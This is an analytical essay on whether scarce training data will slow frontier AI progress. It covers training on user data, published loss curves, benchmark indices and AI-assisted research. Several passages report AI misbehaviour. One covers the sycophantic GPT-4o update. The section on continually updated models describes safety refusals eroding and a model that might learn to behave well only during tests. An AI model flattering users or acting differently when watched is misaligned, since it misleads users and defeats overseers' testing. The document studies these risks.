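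OpenAI had not caught the problem in testing. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. Researchers told Fortune (2025) that the whole industry had this problem and that fully solving it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

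Approval measures satisfaction, which reflects a model's ability only to the extent that the user can judge the answer. A programmer soon finds out if a program crashes, but a patient who asks about a symptom may prefer a reassuring answer and be unable to tell that it is wrong. So ratings are least informative about the difficult questions on which a frontier model most needs to improve. Cursor's measure of whether an edit survives is better because programmers usually replace code that fails, though code with a hidden flaw can also survive.

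### A year of messages

People were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when it had over 700 million weekly users, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The number of weekly users had reached 1.2 billion by November 2026, according to Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, in a report by Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). If each person still sends as many messages as in 2025:

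2.5 billion messages × 7 days ÷ 700 million users ≈ 25 messages per user per week

25 messages × 1.2 billion users × 52 weeks ≈ 1.6 trillion messages a year.

The true number may be higher, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people use ChatGPT more often over time. Converting messages to tokens requires guessing their length. At 20 tokens each, a year of messages would contain about 31 trillion tokens, and at 100 tokens each, about 156 trillion. Either figure, from ChatGPT alone, is many times the 1.3 to 5.3 trillion usable tokens that new web pages add in a year.

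A model could learn much less from this text than the number of tokens suggests, because much of it is repetitive. A study of 1.5 million conversations by OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming found that most people use ChatGPT for everyday tasks such as finding information and getting practical advice. After training on ten thousand requests for help with a cover letter, a model would learn little from another.

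The model also writes a large part of each conversation. If a 50-token question gets a 400-token answer, the person wrote a ninth of the text. The rest is synthetic, and usually nobody has checked it.

Simple reactions, such as accepting or rejecting a suggestion, carry even less information. Tab gets 400 million requests a day, or 146 billion a year. Even if every request led to a suggestion that the user accepted or rejected, and users accepted a quarter of them, each decision would carry 0.81 bits. A year of these decisions would carry as much information as the unpredictable part of about 70 million 500-word web pages. Common Crawl finds several times that many new pages in a month.

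Most people also ask a model about things they don't know, so they cannot teach it the answer. But some users provide valuable new information, such as an engineer who builds a part from a model's design and reports that it cracked. Dong and colleagues argue that most human expertise has never been published and exists only in private work, where AI products can now record it. This unpublished expertise is the best reason to expect data from users to raise frontier capability, but collecting it depends on a small fraction of users and their willingness to let a company keep what they reveal.

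### Permission to train on private work

Several companies say they train their models on what users do. Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on chats from users who allowed it. OpenAI confirmed in its accounts of the GPT-4o update that it had trained on ratings from ChatGPT users. Cursor turns users' responses, such as accepting an edit, into rewards, and has used records of customers' sessions to train a general model. Tencent began with its own employees, whose data was easier to access, but Dong and colleagues still consider it essential to strictly remove personal and proprietary details.

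The most instructive data is often the most confidential. A bank's corrections to a model's code might reveal an unusual technique and how the bank's security works. Removing the sensitive details may also remove what made the example useful. In October 2026, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that engineers had discovered a potential problem while Cursor was developing an AI agent for SpaceX, before the acquisition was complete. Customers who fear leaks can refuse to let their data be used for training or choose another product, so a developer can't count on getting all the data its product generates.

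### Updates that outrun their safety tests

Even a developer with permission for everything would need to test each new version. Safety testers assume that the model they examine before release is the one people will use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how that assumption fails when a model keeps learning from use. A coding assistant might pick up methods of attack from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might also learn to refuse less often, because many people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose and are happier when the model complies. Further training can also make a model forget its safety training.

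Small changes can add up to a large one even if every update passes its tests. Suppose each update lowers a model's refusal rate for dangerous requests by 0.1 percentage points, and the developer's test compares each version with the previous one but detects only drops of at least a full point. Every update passes, but after 100 updates the rate has fallen by ten points. With a new version every five hours, that takes about three weeks. Comparing each version with the original release would catch the decline, if the developer had thought to test refusals.

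Some problems appear only when people use the model. OpenAI needed about two days after the full release of the April update to conclude that the model was misbehaving. On Cursor's schedule of a new version every five hours, nine more versions would have gone out in that time, and it would have been harder to work out which change was responsible. Expert testing is slower still. If it took two weeks, a company on the same schedule would have released 67 more versions by the time the results arrived.

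Automated tests are enough for Cursor partly because its agent has a narrow job. A general model also needs checks on how it handles questions about topics such as suicide and biological weapons. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI concluded that no launch is really small and decided to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several ways to make more frequent updates safer. Developers could limit how far a model may drift from the tested version, keep detailed logs of what it learns, or store safety behaviour in a part of the network that does not change. Regulators could monitor models continuously instead of approving them once. None of these methods is fully developed, and a model that trains on its own test sessions might learn to behave well only during tests.

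The law has a similar gap. Wilf-Townsend points out that the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 decide which models need closer attention by the computing power used to train them, so they could miss a model that became dangerous through use. Responsibility for harm would also be harder to assign. If an insurance agent's daily work gradually taught a model to discriminate, the fault might lie with the agent, the company that adapted the model or the original developer.

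For general models, the practical compromise is to collect feedback continuously and train on it in batches, with a full round of tests before each release. The data is still there a month later, so slow testing delays its use without reducing the supply. But waiting means training on reactions to an older version of the model, which Jackson and colleagues explain is more difficult and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

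## What the record of successive models shows

If a shortage of data had already stopped progress, the newest models would be no better than their predecessors. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the loss of their base models, which shows how pretraining has progressed since 2022 and 2023, and Epoch AI's index of test scores covers the finished models. Both measures were still improving in late 2026, though their improvement sped up about a year and a half apart.

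### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Each model predicted the same held-out text from OpenAI's own codebase. For each model, e^(−loss) is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) it gave to the correct token. The table combines rounded values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with more exact ones from the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

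| Base model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37.2% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 46.8% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 49.7% to 50.7% |

The last row is a guess. Loss is fairly predictable, but the abilities that come with it are not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

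Most of the early improvement came in one step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Over the next two years, the loss fell by only about 0.01, except in the much larger GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. At that point there was good reason to think that Sutskever was right about peak data and that pretraining had reached its limit, but the loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 in February 2026. By GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it had dropped a long way. An unreleased OpenAI model had an even lower loss.

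Cotra and Denain of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. The second line covers only nine months, so its slope is much less certain than the ratio of 7.1 makes it look.

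In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) took the chart as long-awaited confirmation from a closed company that pretraining still works. He would also like to see the same losses plotted against training computation. A chart by date can't show whether each improvement took more computation than the last.

### Why the loss began to fall faster

The most concrete explanation is a backlog of delayed work, proposed by gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, in *gw's Shortform*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. According to gw, OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, so it had spare computing power once it solved the problem. Five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, which leaves time for another very large training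 run, since outside estimates put such a run at three or four months. gw treats this as the leading hypothesis but doesn't claim it is certain. If it is right, the steep fall should end when the backlog and the spare computing power run out.

Faster research would imply the opposite, because better models would help build the next ones and the fall could continue or steepen. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argued that such a speed-up was under way two weeks before OpenAI's figures appeared. The evidence comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Outsiders cannot check much of this because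 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings even for the people who saw it.

More computing power is part of gw's explanation for OpenAI, but it seems less important at Anthropic. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). At 20 tokens per weight, a run of that size would use about 18 trillion tokens, about as many as Alibaba used for Qwen2.5 in 2024. Anthropic may well train smaller models on more text, but the figure suggests a company could still advance the frontier without an extraordinary amount of text.

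Better training data could also have lowered the loss, as could data that simply suits the test. Toby Ord has objected that recent models train on more code, which would help them predict OpenAI's code without making them better in general. Ivanov checked this on open models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The losses on all three rose and fell together, so the choice of code mattered little. That makes Ord's objection less likely to explain the whole fall, although OpenAI's models might differ. More ordinary text is an even less likely explanation, since the refitted Chinchilla formula gives a fall of only 0.021 for twenty times as much.

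Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which may have distorted the early part of the curve. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart does not correct for this change. Suppose the new method splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens. A model that predicts the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.91 ÷ 0.9, or 1.01, because the same total error is spread over fewer tokens. The change could therefore have hidden some real progress during the apparent pause after GPT-4. The held-out set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

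The backlog explanation fits OpenAI's dates best, and it doesn't require a change in the pace of research. AI could still have helped clear the backlog faster.

### Anthropic's curve and what loss leaves out

OpenAI's backlog cannot have affected another company's models, so Anthropic's curve is a useful comparison. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, shows the curve from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports a large drop in loss for the November model and a clear jump in capability over Fable 5.2. Loss therefore fell steeply at both companies late in 2026, which suggests a shared cause, such as new methods or help from AI. But one unreleased model is weak evidence for a trend.

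Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but describes three drawbacks of using it as a limit. Two of them also affect how much one can infer from the curves about whether progress will stall.

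Loss does not measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4.5 has a lower (better) loss than o3, but it scores 137 on Anthropic's version of the capability index while o3 scores 149, according to oaoage.

A developer can also shift a model's loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z, and so assigns zero probability to any token containing one. Because loss is calculated from the logarithm of that probability, a single Z in the test makes the model's average loss infinite, however capable it is otherwise. Smaller effects of the same kind make it risky to infer much from a change in loss of one or two hundredths.

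The remaining drawback Kaplan raises is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Both points imply that Anthropic expects a company to keep improving its products even if its base models are frozen.

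### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single test can track models for several years, because early models fail nearly all the questions on a hard test and later ones answer nearly all the questions on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a score of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the method for a similar index limited to mathematics. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

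p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Software searches for the values of θ, a and b that best match all the results at once. When a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time. One unit of extra ability raises that to 73%, two units to 88% and four to 98%. Ability can keep rising on this scale after a test is nearly full, as long as other tests still have harder questions. The price is that a point has no fixed practical meaning, and ten points at the top may not be worth the same as ten at the bottom.

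| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

Progress sped up after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Such models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record-setting models with and without this training. Scores rose by 14 points a year with it and 6 without it. If the slower trend had continued, the best model of June 2026 would have scored about 144, but Fable 5 scored more than 18 points higher.

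For its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later results. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of the measures: the ECI, the mathematics index, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Several steadily accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not establish an exact rate of progress.

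The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, which recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. The data included only about a year of models from before the change, so an acceleration could have gone undetected. Still, the three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

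Newer models continued the rise. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra later took the top two places overall. Small differences between scores from different dates, such as the 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol in Epoch's September data compared with Lee's 162, mean little. This is partly because the index moved to a new statistical method, described in Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Ivanov cites a newer Epoch estimate that the frontier is rising by 16.6 points a year.

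High scores on tests do not guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the index. This single round of testing shows the level the models have reached, but not whether they have stopped improving.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies at the frontier, sped up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of notes begun in 2024, breaks the index down by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025 and has since been higher than OpenAI's, because it was slightly higher before the doubling. If AI assistance were repeatedly speeding up research, one might expect several doublings at each company. nostalgebraist finds only one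 at each, and suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) finds that Anthropic's figures fit well with a mixed explanation, in which the larger Mythos models brought a single jump and capability then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. Capability is rising quickly whether the faster rate came from a one-time change in method or from a cycle in which each model speeds up the next, but a one-time change gives less reason to expect further acceleration.

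### Why test scores did not speed up in 2026

The index has no bend like the one Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's loss. OpenAI's standard models gained 3.3 points in the four months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, then 7.8 in the seven months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about 10 points a year before the change and 13 or 14 after it. The speed-up is certainly far less than sevenfold, and it could be chance, because each score is uncertain by about two points either way.

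The mismatch is larger than it first looks. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the ECI rose by nearly 9 points. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would add almost 50 points a year. Even if better post-training produced half of GPT-4.5's gain, the falling loss alone should have added about 25 points a year. Either the ECI gain for a given fall in loss must vary, or something else must have held the scores back.

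The scale may compress gains at the top, where few tests are hard enough to separate the best models, or OpenAI's code may measure progress unusually generously. Reinforcement learning may also have been adding less than it had in 2024 and 2025, while better base models made up the difference. Khatri and colleagues' curves, which flatten as training continues, make that plausible. This third explanation matters more to the stall argument than the other two, because progress would then depend more on pretraining than it did two years earlier, and a shortage of text could matter more in future. The published figures can't separate these explanations, since no company has released both the loss and the amount of reinforcement learning for each of its 2026 models.

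### Successive releases from one base model

Comparing releases that share a base model is the most direct test of premise 4, because any gain between them must come from what the developer did after pretraining. All scores in the table are from Epoch.

| Earlier and later release | Time between them | ECI | Evidence that they share a base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May and November 2024 | 6 months | 128.8 to 129.4 | Same name |
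| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March and June 2025 | 2 months | 144.6 to 145.8 | Same name |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Less than 1 month | 133.1 to 139.7 | DeepSeek's own account |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April and August 2026 | Less than 4 months | 149.2 to 155.2 | Same name |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 months | 130.0 to 141.8 | Nearly equal loss |
| GPT-4o and o3 | 11 months | 128.8 to 147.1 | Nearly equal loss |

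Some updates hardly changed the score. GPT-4o gained half a point in six months, well within the margin of error. Google's May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.6 points lower than the March version, and the June version made up the loss. These updates may have improved style, speed or reliability, as OpenAI intended its later update to GPT-5.6 Sol to do, but they are poor evidence that updates advance the frontier.

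The gains were much bigger where the developer added a large amount of reinforcement learning. The score rose by 18 points from GPT-4o to o3, as much as the older trend would have produced in three years. Lorica attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. o3 set a new record on the index when it came out, so this was a gain in frontier capability and not just a weaker model catching up. If the two models do share a base, Premise 4 is hard to maintain.

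That is uncertain, because two base models that OpenAI trained separately could have nearly the same loss by coincidence. The AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* guesses that OpenAI built the released o3 on GPT-4.1, and that the o3 it demonstrated in December 2024 was a different model. GPT-4.1 scored 137.5, so if the guess is right, o3's advantage over the ordinary model from the same base shrinks from 18 points to between 9 and 10. That would still be more than a year's progress at the older rate.

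The same doubt applies to the Claude models, though an intermediate version helps show where the gain came from. oaoage reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal loss and scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. More than two thirds of the improvement came with 3.7, which Epoch counts as a reasoning model.

DeepSeek provides firmer evidence because it publishes how it trains its models. It made R1 by further training V3's base model. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3, and the 90% intervals for the two scores don't overlap. The May 2025 update to R1, which appears to have kept the same base, added another 2.3 points to reach 142.0. Two rounds are too few to establish diminishing returns, but a smaller second gain is what one would expect if the first large round of reinforcement learning produced the easiest improvements. The August 2026 update to V4-Pro was more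 encouraging because it added 6 points to a model that could already reason at length. However, DeepSeek's V4 was several points behind the frontier, and a model that is behind has more to learn from stronger ones.

Some of the gain from reasoning models comes from using more computation to answer each question, not from better weights. Training taught the models to use that extra computation well. Epoch AI points out that longer answers, heavier reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of use arrived within months of one another. Comparing test scores therefore cannot show how much each change contributed.

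There is almost no evidence for Anthropic's newest models. dprkay noticed that two unreleased models in METR's chart had the same dates as public ones and inferred that each pair came from one pretrained model at different stages. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this inference. The models in each pair differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's index, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year.

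Ivanov's study of open models avoids the need to identify shared bases one by one. It covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion weights. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts each model's ECI from two things, the loss of its base model and its release date:

ECI = constant + (effect of loss × loss) + (effect of time × release date).

The effect of time, meaning the expected yearly improvement between models whose base models predict text equally well, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group were gaining 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress (52%) would have continued even if their base models had not become better at predicting text. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

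By this estimate, if base models stopped improving altogether, capability growth would slow to half its former rate rather than stall. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the closed companies at the frontier, particularly if every company had to rely on post-training at once. Those companies might also gain less because open developers can train on text written by stronger commercial models, so some of the open developers' gains at a fixed loss may come from another company's better base model.

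### How soon a stall would be visible

The record shows that progress had not stalled by late 2026, at least in mathematics, programming and the other abilities the index covers. It is much less informative about 2027 or 2028, because a stall would take time to distinguish from an ordinary gap between releases.

Epoch's forecast gives a rough idea of how long a stall or slowdown would take to become noticeable. For each date, it includes a range that should contain the next record-setting model's score 90% of the time. If progress had stopped completely in June 2026 with Fable 5, which scored 162.5, the stall would have looked unusual after about 14 weeks, when the bottom of the range passed that score in mid-September. A slowdown from 14 points a year to 6 would have taken about six months to look unusual. In fact, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 exceeded Fable 5's score, and stronger models followed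 in November.

In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had an unreleased model with a lower loss than any they had released, so the next generation of products will probably be better too. Forecasts beyond that depend on whether the causes of the recent gains will last. The possible causes range from a backlog that OpenAI has nearly cleared to a self-reinforcing process.

Progress has paused before and then resumed, which is a reason for caution on both sides. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, while no later model has led for much more than three months. OpenAI's published loss hardly moved in the same period. By early 2024, someone arguing that progress must stall could have cited a year without a better model and the first warnings about scarce text. The next advance came from reinforcement learning, which needed no large new supply of human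 writing. The largest open training sets had already stopped growing when OpenAI's loss started to fall quickly again in 2026.

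## Whether data sets the pace of progress

Scores have kept rising, so progress has not stalled so far, but it might have been faster with more or better data. In small-scale pretraining, six years of improvements to datasets helped more than six years of improvements to model design. But the gain from datasets came mostly from choosing text well, which can continue even if new text runs short.

### Inputs that can and cannot replace one another

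A bottleneck is an input whose shortage limits a process, so that adding more of the other inputs achieves little. A factory with 400 wheels can build only 100 cars, however many engines it has. A shortage of land limits a farmer less, because extra fertiliser can make up for some of the missing land.

Suppose an AI company puts 100 units of research and 100 units of data into its models each year and makes 100 units of progress. If research cannot replace data, yearly progress equals the smaller of the two inputs. If research can partly replace data, a simple formula for yearly progress is √(research × data).

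| Research work | Data | Progress if research can't replace data | Progress if it partly can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 400 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

In the last row, quadrupling the research makes up for losing three quarters of the data, but only if research can substitute for data. If it can't, the company still makes 25 units of progress a year. Under a strict bottleneck, the scarce input determines the pace of progress, which stops only when that input runs out completely.

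The same reasoning applies to research work. If a researcher spends half their time writing code and AI makes coding ten times faster, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the time, so the researcher gets about 1.8 times as much done. Even if coding were instant, the researcher would get only twice as much done. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses this kind of limit to analyse how much AI speeds up Anthropic's staff.

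Data seems to lie between the two extremes, because large amounts of computation can replace some text. Kim and colleagues, for example, got the benefit of several times more text by using far more computation.

### Six years of datasets and model designs

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) tried to separate the contributions of data and model design. They took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers the network's architecture, the method for adjusting its weights, and settings such as the learning rate. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection from which a trained classifier had removed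 lower-quality pages.

They trained models with different combinations of recipes and datasets, using up to 10^19 operations for each model. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because loss would not have been a fair measure for models trained on different text. They also repeated runs with different random starting points to reduce the noise.

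At 10^19 operations, the improvement in data was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much computation, and the improvement in model design to using 3.7 times as much. It is reasonable to multiply these gains because they were largely independent. Adding one effect for the dataset and another for the recipe accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

| Source of the gain | Over six years | Average per year | Time to a tenfold gain |
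|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 times | 1.51 times | 5.6 years |
| Better model design | 3.7 times | 1.24 times | 10.6 years |
| Both | 44 times | 1.88 times | 3.6 years |

If data had stopped improving in 2019, efficiency would still have risen 1.24-fold a year. A tenfold gain would have taken almost three times as long, so progress would have slowed severely but not stalled.

Growth in computing power reduces the effect. If a company also triples its training computation every year, the combined gain is 5.6-fold a year with better data and 3.7-fold without it. A tenfold gain then takes 16 months with better data and 21 months without it.

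### Better data is not the same as more data

At 20 tokens per weight, a budget of 10^19 operations suits a model with about 290 million weights trained on 5.8 billion tokens of text. OpenWebText already had more text than that in 2019. If Patel and Han's models were anywhere near this ratio, the larger size of the newer datasets can explain little of the twelvefold gain, and those datasets must have helped because their text was more useful.

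Developers can keep improving their selection of training data without any new writing, by applying a better filter to pages they collected years ago. A large stock of pages also helps, because the best 6 billion tokens out of 10 trillion are likely to be much better than the best 6 billion out of 9 billion.

But better filtering stops helping once a developer has found the best pages in a fixed collection. Patel and Han note that if synthetic data cannot usefully enlarge the collection, the main source of pretraining progress will stall. They had no particular reason to expect a stall, and their experiment did not test for one. Kang and colleagues' results with rephrased pages are mildly encouraging, but cover only one round of rewriting.

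### Why the balance may differ at the frontier

The largest runs in the experiment used about 600,000 times less computation than Llama 3 70B. Small models have limited capacity, so the quality of their training data matters a great deal. A large model can train on plenty of mediocre text and still learn what is useful in it. If its developer filters too strictly, the model has to train on the remaining text dozens of times, which can do more harm than including lower-quality text.

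Much of the benefit of better designs also does not appear in small runs. In a very large run, gradients can grow out of control, memory can run out and training can become impossibly slow. Patel and Han argue that model research contributed mainly by removing such obstacles, which made larger amounts of computation usable. These obstacles seldom arise in a model with a few hundred million weights. Both differences suggest that data matters less at the frontier, relative to design, than the figures of 12.0 and 3.7 imply.

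The experiment also leaves out reinforcement learning and whatever companies keep secret. Easy tests are weak evidence about long or difficult work, where the right data might matter more.

Estimates of design gains also depend heavily on how they are measured. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, entrants cut the training time about 25-fold in less than two years without better data. Some of that speedup came from code that made better use of the chips, which would not show up in Patel and Han's count of operations. Still, the 25-fold gain is far larger than the 3.7-fold gain and took a third of the time.

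Estimates for larger models are higher. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Such estimates usually count better data as part of the gain. If data accounted for the same share as in Patel and Han's experiment, about two thirds on a logarithmic scale, efficiency would rise 1.9-fold a year without any improvement in data. That share probably doesn't carry over exactly, but the calculation gives some idea of how much progress could continue if data stopped improving.

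Some of the sixfold gain may depend on growth in computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But at the old scale of 10^25, the new methods do only as well as the old ones would with 2.5 × 10^25, a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson thinks the difference is small if companies measure their progress every few months, and calls on them to publish the figures needed to check this.

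### What faster research at Anthropic implies about data

METR's study of Anthropic offers a test of whether data is a strict bottleneck at a leading company. If it were, speeding up research would not have sped up progress, as in the second row of the first table.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

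The central figure depends on the method of analysis, and other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. That lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to tests than its competitors' models.

If the speed-up is real, either data was not a strict bottleneck or AI also sped up data production. Both possibilities are evidence against a hard limit from data, at least for the well-specified tasks that METR measured. Developers can create practice material most easily for these tasks, so the result is much weaker evidence about legal judgement or running a business.

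*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how closely METR looked at data.

A partial bottleneck is much harder to rule out. Cotra estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working for progress to double:

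1. Capability depends on training computation and on methods that make better use of it. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve more than twice as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these count equally and can partly replace each other, the work must speed up by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times.
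3. Each new improvement is harder to find than the last, which raises the estimate to around 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra's calculation has no input for data. If data were a third input with equal weight and a fixed supply, the second step would cube instead of square, giving 8 to 27. The staff's estimate is too rough to show which version is right, so a lack of data could be slowing Anthropic considerably even while progress doubles.

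Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that handing more tasks to AI speeds up progress. Software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much better off their users are. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work that is hard to specify as a task, and so to remain a bottleneck. This is a good objection to charts of how much work AI does, but a weaker one to METR's main figure, which is based on the abilities of the finished models.

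### Can AI speed up the making of data?

Much work on data consists of experiments that a computer can run and score. A researcher proposes a filter, trains a small model on the text it keeps, tests the model and compares the result with the previous best. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would finish a training run of 10^19 operations in about seven hours, so a thousand chips could test a thousand filters overnight. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt told Patel that many past improvements in pretraining data look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error.

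Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that public datasets improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic data, and that machine-learning researchers made these improvements, not experts in law or chemistry. If AI can do machine-learning research, it should also be able to improve datasets in these ways.

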